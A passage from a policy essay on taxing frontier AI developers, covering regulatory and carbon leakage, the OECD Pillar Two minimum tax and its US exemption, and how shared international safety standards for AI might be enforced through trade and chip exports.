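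Bank lending responds more strongly, perhaps because money is easier to move than a smelter. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examined what happened when British regulators made individual banks hold more capital against losses. Those banks lent less, but branches of foreign banks, which the requirements didn't cover, lent more. The extra lending replaced about a third of what the regulated banks had cut.

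*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found that banks sent funds to countries with fewer regulations, and that this tendency was much stronger when the country was developed and protected property and creditors well. A developer committing tens of billions of dollars to data centres would probably care about the same protections. That makes Singapore a more plausible destination than a poor country with no AI rules, and helps explain why the Emirates have worked to reassure American investors.

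Ships are the extreme case, because an owner can change a ship's nationality on paper. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a little under half of the world's merchant shipping by carrying capacity, although owners in those countries control only a small part of it. Shipping became safer even as owners chose such flags of convenience. The insurer Allianz counted more than 200 large ships lost each year in the early 1990s and 27 in 2024. Better ships and navigation explain part of the fall, and port inspections made the standards a ship has to meet depend less on its flag.

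These industries differ in what has to move. A ship's owner moves a registration, a bank moves money, and a polluting company has to move a factory. Moving a frontier laboratory is closest to moving a factory, while sending a training run to another country is closer to moving money, so companies would probably move laboratories less often than training runs. The comparison is imperfect because frontier AI development depends on a few thousand scarce researchers, and none of these industries does.

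### When other places copied the stricter rule

Strict rules have also spread. California limited car exhaust in the 1960s, before the federal government did, and more than a dozen states later adopted its standards. Carmakers didn't want to build different cars for different states or give up California's buyers. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995).

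AI laws have started to spread in a similar way, from California to New York and Illinois, despite active federal opposition to state rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls such transparency rules the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

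New York moved its AI law towards California's weaker one even though no developer had left. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this alignment a "Sacramento Effect". The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version that the governor signed in March 2026 caps those fines at $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

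Constantin reports that OpenAI also asked for stricter rules: it had opposed SB 53, but called for a stronger version after the Hugging Face hack. A serious accident can therefore change what companies want from the law faster than tax competition does.

### Foreign rivals can grow without anyone moving

A levy could shift development towards weaker rules even if every American laboratory stayed. Taxed developers might raise prices or train fewer models, and foreign rivals could take their customers. Economists measure this kind of displacement with the leakage rate:

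leakage rate = increase in the activity abroad ÷ decrease at home.

If a levy reduced American frontier training by 100 units and foreign training rose by 20, the foreign increase would offset 20 per cent of the reduction, leaving the world with 80 fewer units. Total risk would rise only if the foreign training were more than five times as dangerous per unit as the American training it replaced. If the offset were 80 per cent, that threshold would fall to 1.25 times.

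Researchers have studied leakage most carefully for carbon emissions. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 25 forecasting studies. Predicted leakage ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, and averaged 14 per cent, when countries with a carbon price did nothing about imports.

Measured leakage has often been lower. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) followed the emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market made them shift emissions out of Europe. But *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that accepting limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in a country's imports from countries without limits by about 8 per cent.

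European carbon prices were low in those years, and governments gave many permits to exposed industries for free. The results therefore show that a mild carbon price caused little leakage, but they are weaker evidence about a severe levy. AI computing could also leak far more than carbon while advanced chips are scarce. If a tax leads an American developer to order fewer chips, Nvidia can sell the rest to other buyers, and close to 100 per cent of the suppressed computing might reappear. But many of those buyers would also be American, and export controls keep the chips from most Chinese companies. Much of the displaced computing would also run existing models rather than train new frontier models.

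The foreign developers best placed to benefit are Chinese. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In late 2026 the strongest models with published weights are still Chinese and still some months behind. If a levy slowed American progress by 10 per cent and left Chinese progress unchanged, American developers would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, and a seven-month lead would last almost six years. If the levy slowed American progress by 30 per cent, the lead would last about two years.

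Even that calculation may overstate the danger. Chinese developers learn from American models and publications, so slowing American developers would probably slow Chinese ones too. But the American lead would disappear sooner if AI systems began doing most of the research, because a small difference in computing power could then produce a large difference in progress.

Safety could suffer once American developers lose customers, even before they lose their lead. When a company replaces an American model with a Chinese one that it runs on its own machines, nobody outside the company monitors it for misuse, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone finds a serious fault. A user can also remove many of the model's safeguards with modest extra training. Some American companies have published weights too, so this is a risk of open weights more than of Chinese models. A token tax that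 doesn't cover self-hosted models would increase the risk.

### Would a taxed developer cut its safety spending?

A levy leaves a company with less money, and safety work is an obvious place to cut because its benefits are hard to see. No study has measured this effect at AI developers, but there is evidence from other industries. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable American airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injuries increased when companies had more debt or lost cash, and decreased when they received unexpected cash.

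Both results concern companies that were short of money. Alphabet could pay a moderate levy and still afford any safety team it wanted. OpenAI is making large losses, so it would have more reason to economise on safety, though it would owe little under a profit tax for now. A tax on computing or revenue would be more worrying because loss-making companies would also have to pay it.

The design of the tax also affects the price of safety work. Companies deduct salaries from taxable profit, so at a tax rate of 21 per cent, $100 spent on safety researchers costs a profitable developer $79 after tax. At 31 per cent it costs $69, though the company has less money overall. A compute tax makes safety tests that need many chips more expensive, unless the government exempts them. An exemption would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research, so a cash grant for independent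 testing might be easier to police.

A company's priorities may affect safety more than tax does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI fell short because it was competing for customers and needed the chips for products, not because of a tax.

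*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), a mathematical model of competing AI teams, finds that teams can take greater risks when they are closer in capability. A levy that covered only the leading developers could therefore weaken safety indirectly, by reducing their lead and making them take more safety risks to stay ahead. A levy that also applied to foreign rivals' sales would be less likely to do this, because both sides would pay it.

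### Abiri's case against trading safety for speed

If foreign rivals are the real danger, a government might drop its own safety rules to help its developers. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri of Peking University argues against this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri says the policy makes sense only if three things are true: a temporary lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than weak supervision takes away.

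Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. On a mathematics test, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. These figures are old, and they exaggerate the convergence because both countries' models were approaching full marks, so the gap had to shrink. A better measure is how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones, which has been more stable.

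The evidence on whether rules slow companies down is mixed. Abiri points out that China, the supposedly unregulated competitor, held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months for a security assessment. That weakens the claim that American rules would give China an advantage, but it also shows that an assessment can cause a serious delay. Abiri adds that later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard.

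Drug regulation is a better example. A 1992 reform let the American regulator charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. The median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before the reform to 9.9 months in recent years, while approvals rose. The fees made safety regulation faster, and companies accepted them because they got quicker decisions in return. New York's charge on large AI developers has a similar structure, although the state has no power to approve their models.

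Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. Companies that completed a British programme for testing financial products under supervision later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, but promising companies may have been more likely to complete it. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of large investors wanted clearer rules, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be expensive, and puts the extra cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, at more than $50 billion a year.

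Abiri is writing about safety rules, so only part of the case applies to a levy. Clear rules can save companies time and make investors more confident, but a tax bill doesn't. The point about short leads applies to a levy too. If rivals catch up within months whatever a country does, a levy that delays the country's developers by a few months sacrifices little lasting advantage.

The best reply is that if rivals catch up quickly, the case for restraint weakens as much as the case for racing. If the United States makes its developers delay a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, and a foreign developer publishes a similar model seven months later, the delay has postponed the danger by seven months. A lead of that length could also be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly, and whoever gave it up might never regain it.

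This reply is persuasive about long mandatory delays, but much less so about existing rules. Publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents within days costs a company with billions of dollars in revenue almost nothing, and it's hard to see how doing so could lose it seven months. Those seven months would also be valuable if a government used them to screen orders for synthetic DNA and repair vulnerable software, because such defences work against dangerous models from any country.

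## Has the global minimum tax stopped countries undercutting each other?

A government has less reason to fear that a tax will drive companies away if other governments have promised not to charge much less. In October 2021, 137 countries and territories agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they operate. This agreement, known as Pillar Two, has gone further than any other attempt at a shared minimum standard for business taxes. It was the second part of a wider deal negotiated through the OECD, and the first countries began applying it in 2024.

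### How the tax works

The minimum tax applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and operations in more than one country. Anthropic now takes in that much in about five days. As OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell* explains, a group makes a separate calculation for each country where it operates:

1. It takes its profit in that country from its financial accounts, with some adjustments.
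2. It adds up its taxes on that profit. Payroll, property and sales taxes don't count.
3. It divides the tax by the profit, which gives its effective rate there.
4. If the rate is below 15 per cent, it owes a top-up tax.

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − substance deduction)

The substance deduction exempts some profit in countries where the group has staff, buildings or machines. According to the accounting firm PwC, it began at 10 per cent of payroll and 8 per cent of the book value of tangible assets, and both rates fall every year for ten years. In 2026 they are 9.4 and 7.4 per cent. From 2033 both will be 5 per cent, which Law360's *Draft Min. Tax Rules Apply €750M Threshold Over 2 Of 4 Years* reported as the base rate when the OECD published the draft rules.

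The country where the group earned the profit collects the top-up tax first, if it has a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country collects it. If that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates divide the tax according to the group's staff and assets in each.

### A profit of 100 in a country with no tax

Suppose a developer's subsidiary makes a profit of 100 in a country that has no profit tax. The top-up tax is 15 before the deduction, which reduces it by an amount that depends on what the subsidiary has in that country.

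| What the subsidiary has | Payroll | Tangible assets | Top-up tax in 2026 | Top-up tax from 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rights to a model | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| A research laboratory | 100 | 20 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| A data centre | 10 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

For the data centre in 2026, the deduction is 0.9 for payroll plus 74 for assets, so the tax applies to only about 25 of the 100.

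The deduction does little to attract researchers. Moving one who earns $1 million to the zero-tax country would save the group about $14,000 a year. But the deduction can save a lot of tax on machines, because the group pools everything it has in a country. If it already reports profits from its models there, a new data centre shelters those profits too. A $50 billion site would reduce the top-up tax by up to $555 million in its first full year, although the saving would shrink quickly as the chips lost value. The maximum first-year saving is over six times what such a site would owe under Representative Salinas's electricity tax.

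### Why refusing to collect gains a tax haven little

Under an ordinary agreement to raise taxes, a tax haven does best by staying out and attracting companies from the countries that join. Pillar Two mostly removes that advantage. If the zero-tax country in the example doesn't collect the 15, the parent company's country does. The company pays the same either way, so the haven gives up the revenue without attracting any companies.

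Governments seem to adopt domestic top-up taxes to stop other countries from collecting the tax instead. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) compared 104 countries in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*. When the share of a country's main investor countries that collect the tax from their own multinationals was 10 percentage points higher, the country was 7.7 points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if governments had that motive.

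A low-tax country has an incentive to tax profits up to the minimum only if another government would otherwise collect the difference. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands still have no profit tax and no domestic top-up tax. A multinational group can save tax there if its parent company's country doesn't collect the difference and the group does little business in countries that would. The United States, China and India have not adopted the rules, and most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese.

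### The exemption for American groups

The US government helped negotiate Pillar Two but later objected to other countries taxing American companies under it. In 2025 Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, and dropped it when the other members of the G7 promised an exemption. All 147 members of the wider negotiating group then approved a "side-by-side" arrangement, announced in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

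The terms, dated 5 January 2026, are in OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). For financial years from 2026, a group whose ultimate parent is in a qualifying country owes top-up tax only to countries where it earned the profit. The other two kinds of government can't collect from it. To qualify, a country needs three main things:

- a tax rate on profits of at least 20 per cent;
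- a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on the profits in companies' accounts;
- a tax on its companies' foreign profits, with no material risk that they bear less than 15 per cent overall.

The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for tax transparency, points out that these criteria mirror existing US law. Only the United States has qualified so far, and other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

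American companies still face a minimum tax. Since the start of 2026, the United States has charged 12.6 per cent on most of their foreign profits, less a credit for 90 per cent of the foreign tax they pay. Suppose an American developer earns 100 in a haven from the rights to a model. If the haven has a domestic top-up tax, the developer pays the haven 15 and owes the United States nothing more. If the haven doesn't, the developer pays the United States 12.6. A haven without the tax therefore gives up 15 in revenue to save the developer only 2.4.

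There is a loophole, however, because the American tax pools foreign profits from all countries. A developer that pays a lot of tax in Germany may have spare credits to use against the American tax on its profits in the haven, so its saving there could approach the full 15%. Koch and colleagues expect the arrangement to lead more low-tax countries to refuse a domestic top-up tax. That seems likely for places whose main customers are American groups, though a haven would have to be confident that those groups had enough spare credits.

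The arrangement also makes leaving the United States less attractive. The exemption depends on where the ultimate parent company is, so a developer that moved its parent to Ireland would lose it, and all its profits, including those earned in the United States, would come under the full rules. The members have promised to review the arrangement by 2029, and the OECD text lists such moves, known as inversions, among the things they will look for. A new AI levy wouldn't put the exemption at risk, because it wouldn't weaken the taxes that qualified the United States for it.

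### What has happened since 2024

Of the 218 tax systems for which Koch and colleagues had data, 63 had adopted at least part of Pillar Two by 2026, and only 33 had adopted all of it. Adoption is most advanced in Europe, largely because an EU directive requires it. Many of the 155 systems that have adopted none of it are small economies that few multinationals use, so the absence of the United States, China and India matters more than the number of non-adopters.

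Fourteen of the 22 havens in the study have joined the global minimum tax by adopting a domestic top-up tax. Koch and colleagues don't count Bermuda among them because they classify its new 15 per cent tax on large multinationals as an ordinary profit tax.

| Tax rate on profits | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD average | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Average of 22 havens | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| Bermuda | 0% | 15% |
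| Gibraltar | 10% | 15% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0% | 9% |
| Ireland | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Hungary | 9% | 9% |

The average OECD corporate tax rate had been falling since the early 1980s, so the change of direction is notable. Koch and colleagues warn that governments also needed money after the pandemic, which could explain part of the change. Ireland and Hungary kept their ordinary rates and added a top-up tax for large groups, and the United Arab Emirates did the same in 2025. Smaller companies, including most AI start-ups, can still pay the ordinary rates.

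The OECD estimates that the new tax increased revenue worldwide by €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of global corporate tax receipts, according to a news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026)). The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* stresses that the worldwide gain fell short of the OECD's projections. It argues that the projections included American revenue that other governments were never going to get.

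Companies have not left the havens in large numbers. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a Financial Times interview in which Guernsey's treasury chief said that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were relocating because of the higher tax. In the same article, John Vella of Oxford University cautioned that companies were waiting to see how the rules settled.

The effect on profit shifting is less certain, because the main figures come from a model. The OECD (2026) expects the minimum tax to reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 per cent, and to narrow the gaps between countries' effective tax rates by 19 to 25 per cent. If multinationals shift 36 per cent of their foreign profits to havens without the tax, as the earlier estimate suggests, they would still shift 20 to 28 per cent with it.

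*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Hugger, O'Reilly and Contreras, 2026) uses data from after the tax began to compare groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The larger groups' effective tax rates rose in 2024, but the study found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. This is mildly reassuring about the harm a minimum tax does, but it doesn't show whether companies moved, because the study uses totals for whole groups. A company that closed a laboratory in one country and opened an identical one in another would look unchanged. Groups near the threshold are also far smaller than Alphabet, and data centres planned in 2023 would have gone ahead in 2024 anyway.

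### Countries now compete with credits and subsidies

A government can still give money back to companies, and the way it does so determines whether the minimum tax cancels the benefit. Suppose a group makes a profit of 100, owes 15 in tax and receives a research credit of 10. An ordinary credit reduces its tax to 5, so its effective rate is 5 per cent and it owes a top-up of 10. The credit was worthless. But if the government pays the credit in cash to companies that owe too little tax to use it, the rules usually treat it as income. The effective rate is then 15 ÷ 110, or 13.6 per cent, and the top-up is only 1.5. The group keeps 8.5 of the 10. (This ignores the substance deduction.)

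Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the places that have introduced or redesigned credits to get this treatment. Bermuda paired its new 15 per cent tax with credits that depend partly on how many people a company employs there.

The January 2026 package went further by letting a group count certain credits as tax it has paid, up to 5.5 per cent of the greater of its payroll in the country or the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets. This limit is unusually generous to data centres because chips lose value quickly. If a data centre earns a profit of 100 and its machines lose 200 in value a year, the limit is 11. A country with a 15 per cent tax could charge it only 4 without triggering any top-up. The credit has to be generally available, so a private deal with OpenAI wouldn't qualify.

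Governments can also let companies deduct the full cost of chips immediately, because the rules treat this as delaying tax rather than reducing it. And they can offer foreign researchers low income tax rates, as Denmark did in the 1990s, because the minimum tax applies only to company profits.

Tax havens used to compete mainly for paper profits, so laboratories and data centres mostly stayed where they were. Most of the benefits still available under the minimum tax go to companies that put staff or machines in the country. This competition is probably fairer, and it gives governments more revenue, but it raises more concern about safety arbitrage because it rewards companies for moving the work itself.

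### What the minimum tax does for a country that wants to tax AI

A minimum tax raises the rate a country can charge before companies gain by leaving. In the earlier example of a company choosing between home and abroad, a 15 per cent minimum with no gaps would raise that rate by 11 points, from 31 to 42 per cent. If the substance deduction reduced the foreign tax to 3.8 per cent, as for the data centre in the table, the rise would be only about 3 points.

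Pillar Two sets a minimum rate for taxes on profit, so it doesn't cover most of the levies that governments are considering for AI, such as taxes on computing, electricity, tokens and receipts. A country can charge none of these and still meet the standard. The minimum tax wasn't designed to stop a developer from avoiding an American compute tax by training in Abu Dhabi.

Even an AI tax on profits would leave a large gap between the tax rates on profits reported at home and abroad. If the United States raised its rate from 21 to 31 per cent, a developer could still pay about 15 per cent on profits it reported abroad. Shifting profits abroad would then save more than twice as much as it does now, unless Congress also raised the American minimum on foreign profits.

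OpenAI owes no top-up tax in a country where it makes a loss, and it can carry losses forward to reduce later bills. But the tax is calculated separately for each country, so a loss in the United States doesn't offset a profit in Ireland. The sums are trivial so far. OpenAI's Irish company made so little profit in 2024 that an extra 2.5 per cent would be roughly €10,000, and an exemption for very small operations might remove even that.

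The rules treat the developers' rivals differently. Mistral's parent is French, so it would come under the full rules once its revenue had passed €750 million in at least two of the previous four years. Chinese groups have no side-by-side exemption, so other countries where they operate could collect top-up tax on their lightly taxed profits in China or elsewhere. A Chinese developer with no business abroad would owe no top-up tax.

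### A higher minimum for the most profitable companies

In its newsletter article *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, makes a two-part proposal to build on the OECD deal. It expects AI to shift income from workers to a few extremely profitable companies, most of which pay tax in only a few countries.

The first proposal would raise the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable groups, perhaps to 25 per cent. Each country would still choose its own rates for everyone else. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that the higher minimum would bring in at least $400 billion a year.

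The second would revive and enlarge Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 deal, which has stalled mainly because of American objections. Pillar One would allow countries to tax a quarter of a group's profits above a 10 per cent margin, based on where its customers live. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion, profit of $40 billion and a tenth of its sales in France. Its profit above the margin is $30 billion, and a quarter of that is $7.5 billion. France could tax a tenth of this amount, or $750 million. The Windfall Trust would gradually raise the quarter to as much as a half, at which point France could tax $1.5 billion.

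The second part does more to stop companies from relocating, since a developer can't reduce the French share by moving its laboratory or its legal home. The first part could increase the tax advantage of having machines in the zero-tax country. With a 25 per cent minimum and the deduction rates due from 2033, the subsidiary that holds only the rights to a model would pay 25 per cent and the data centre about 12 per cent. That advantage would grow from 7.6 to 12.6 percentage points. A higher minimum would therefore need a smaller substance deduction and tighter limits on credits.

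The Windfall Trust also worries that companies would split themselves up to stay below the top rate. This seems manageable. Pillar Two already applies to whole corporate groups, so creating more subsidiaries wouldn't help, and few shareholders would want to break up a successful AI developer to save ten percentage points of tax.

American consent is much harder to get. The most profitable AI companies are American, and under the side-by-side arrangement only the countries where they earn their profits can collect the top-up. A 25 per cent minimum would fully apply to them only if nearly every haven adopted it or the United States gave up its exemption. The Windfall Trust accepts that the idea is "a long-term strategy, not a gameplan for 2026", and hopes that an economic crisis caused by AI might change what governments will accept.

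Work on the second part continues slowly. Law360 reports in *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* that member countries have asked the OECD for a plan to carry on with taxing digital business. Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, but Tax Justice Network complains in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) that the European Union and Britain are resisting the convention's strongest measures against profit shifting.

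The United States could do part of this without a treaty. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) proposes strengthening American corporate tax and aligning it better with international action. If Congress raised the minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits to 25 per cent and applied it country by country, the tax would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet wherever they reported their income. But foreign rivals wouldn't pay it, so founders of new AI developers would have a stronger reason to incorporate outside the United States.

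## Could a shared minimum safety standard prevent safety arbitrage?

If every country able to host a frontier laboratory enforced the same basic safety rules, a developer that left over a tax would still have to follow them. Countries could still compete over tax without making AI less safe. But the global minimum tax relies on other governments being able to collect the difference when a haven charges too little, and safety rules have no equivalent. No government can carry out missing safety tests in another country's laboratory. It can only stop the developer from selling the untested model in its own market, or withhold something the other country wants.

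### What a state gains by staying out

A shared minimum standard holds only if every state that could host frontier work would lose at least as much as it would gain by staying outside the agreement. Such a state would gain by attracting development and lose from the members' response, for example if they refused its AI products.

The last state outside a shared standard gains the most from staying out. Suppose the rules drive away work worth $30 billion a year, split equally among the states that stay out, and the members' response costs each of those states $20 billion a year. If three states stayed out, each would get $10 billion of work, and if two did, each would get $15 billion, so any of them would do better to join. But a single outsider would get all $30 billion and come out $10 billion ahead. To bring it in, the members would have to raise its cost of staying out to at least $30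 billion.

A state can also sign the agreement and then fail to enforce it. Members can punish only the breaches they detect, so if p is the chance of detection, a state complies when the expected penalty, p × s, is at least as large as its gain from cheating, g. Suppose s is 25 and each state's g is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The table shows the chance that every possible host complies.

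| Chance of detecting a breach | 3 possible hosts | 5 possible hosts | 10 possible hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 76% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 72% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 60% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

If cheating is detected 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 20, enough to deter even the most tempted state. At 72 per cent it is 18, so one state in ten would gain by cheating, and a group of ten probably contains at least one such state. A standard for frontier AI therefore benefits from how few places have enough power, chips and capital to host the work.

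Penalties for breaking a shared standard matter less if states want to follow it anyway. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe safety as a cooperation problem between companies. They expect more cooperation when companies trust each other, when all of them would suffer from a general race, and when a company that cheats gains little. The same reasoning applies to governments, because a government that fears an accident in its own laboratories gains less from lax rules, and lax rules attract little development if laboratories rarely move.

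### How five existing regimes treat outsiders

Governments have faced this problem in other industries, and have found different ways to make staying out expensive.

| Regime | What it requires | What an outsider or rule-breaker loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basel accords | Banks hold enough capital to absorb losses | Easy access to the main financial centres |
| Port inspections | Ships meet safety and pollution standards | Time, because inspectors can detain the ship |
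| Montreal Protocol | Countries phase out chemicals that destroy ozone | Trade in those chemicals with members |
| Aviation safety ratings | States supervise their airlines properly | New routes to large markets |
| Money-laundering lists | States police dirty money | Foreign investment and cheap banking links |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has had the best results. It banned members from buying ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members and later from selling to them, so a country that stayed out to take over the business would have had few customers. Rich countries also created a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' costs, and China and India joined within two years. Every country in the United Nations now belongs, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. The trade limits were only part of the reason, because chemical companies also developed substitutes.

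The protocol also shows the value of detecting violations without relying on governments to report them honestly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature*, using air samples, that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. No government had reported the breach, and it took about six years to expose. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

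Port inspectors have an advantage over AI regulators because ships come to them. They hold ships registered in countries outside the treaties to the same standards as other ships, so an owner gains little from registering there. Using Swedish records, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008) that ships had 63 per cent fewer defects at their next inspection. Part of that fall may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time.

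In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines but does not impose penalties. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that national governments enforce the standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's supervision falls below ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their US routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. Thailand, downgraded in 2015, took almost ten years to regain its rating.

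The money-laundering lists work mostly through private companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst. To protect themselves, banks and investors become wary of those countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates, one of the most likely hosts for AI development, went on the grey list in March 2022, tightened its controls and came off in February 2024.

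But a country can pass the laws the FATF requires without stopping much crime. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The havens had been under pressure to comply for years, while the rich countries, which had written the rules, had faced much less. The FATF now also judges whether a country's laws achieve 11 practical outcomes.

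The Basel rules on bank capital are also hard to enforce against powerful members. The United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules in 1987, which put pressure on Japan and others whose banks wanted to operate in New York and London. The 1988 Basel accord that followed required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. According to the Basel Committee, large banks in the main member countries raised their average capital ratio from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, although national regulators and investors were also demanding more capital. In 2014 the committee rated the European Union "materially non-compliant" with the newest version of the rules, but the Union faced no penalty.

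These cases suggest that a safety standard works best when members can easily apply the penalty and benefit from doing so. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. AI resembles the ozone chemicals in one useful way, since very few companies make the essential input, in this case advanced chips. It resembles shipping only after a developer offers a model for sale, because other countries have no chance to refuse entry to a dangerous model that a laboratory uses only internally.

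### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation model to AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws met the agreed standards and whose regulators could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the laboratories, which would make it harder for a foreign government to use an inspection to steal secrets. A small country without the expertise could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

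Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and models to those countries. In the stricter version of the plan, a country would have to write both bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

That last condition is the cleverest part of the plan because the punishment would already be law, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid applying it. Usually a government has to find the political will to punish another country, and each hopes that someone else will do it. The condition therefore makes s more certain in the game. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement is harder to start, and that if a major market left, others might follow.

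The import ban is too broad as written. It could cover a car whose designers had used an uncertified chatbot, and customs officers couldn't check that. A ban on selling only the AI service itself would be easier to enforce and still a severe penalty. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer loses a lot of profit with each customer it loses. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in annual revenue, including $30 billion from customers in the members' market, and spends $10 billion serving those customers. If the safety rules cost it $5 billion a year, leaving that market would save the $5 billion but lose $20 billion in profit.

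The hope in the 2023 plan was that governments could agree on a structure within six months of a global summit. They have since held summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India without creating anything like that structure.

### Chips as the reason to join

Later proposals give chips a larger role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international inspectorate had found compliant with the standard. They could resume exports to a state once it met the standard.

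The threat of cutting off new chips would be powerful because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, recently by 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if a country with 5 per cent of the world's computing power received no new chips for two years, its share would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Its existing data centres would keep running, but it could no longer host frontier training.

However, a threat to withhold chips works only if the country would get them by complying. The United States already keeps its best chips from China, whatever safety rules China has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own.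 So for China, the s that comes from chips is currently close to zero, and each year of restrictions gives it more reason to do without American suppliers.

The threat is much more useful with countries such as the Emirates, Malaysia and Brazil, which want American chips and can get them. The chip approval for the Emirates in July came with an investment promise, and a future licence could also depend on the country's safety law. This would not require a treaty, although a later president could easily drop the condition.

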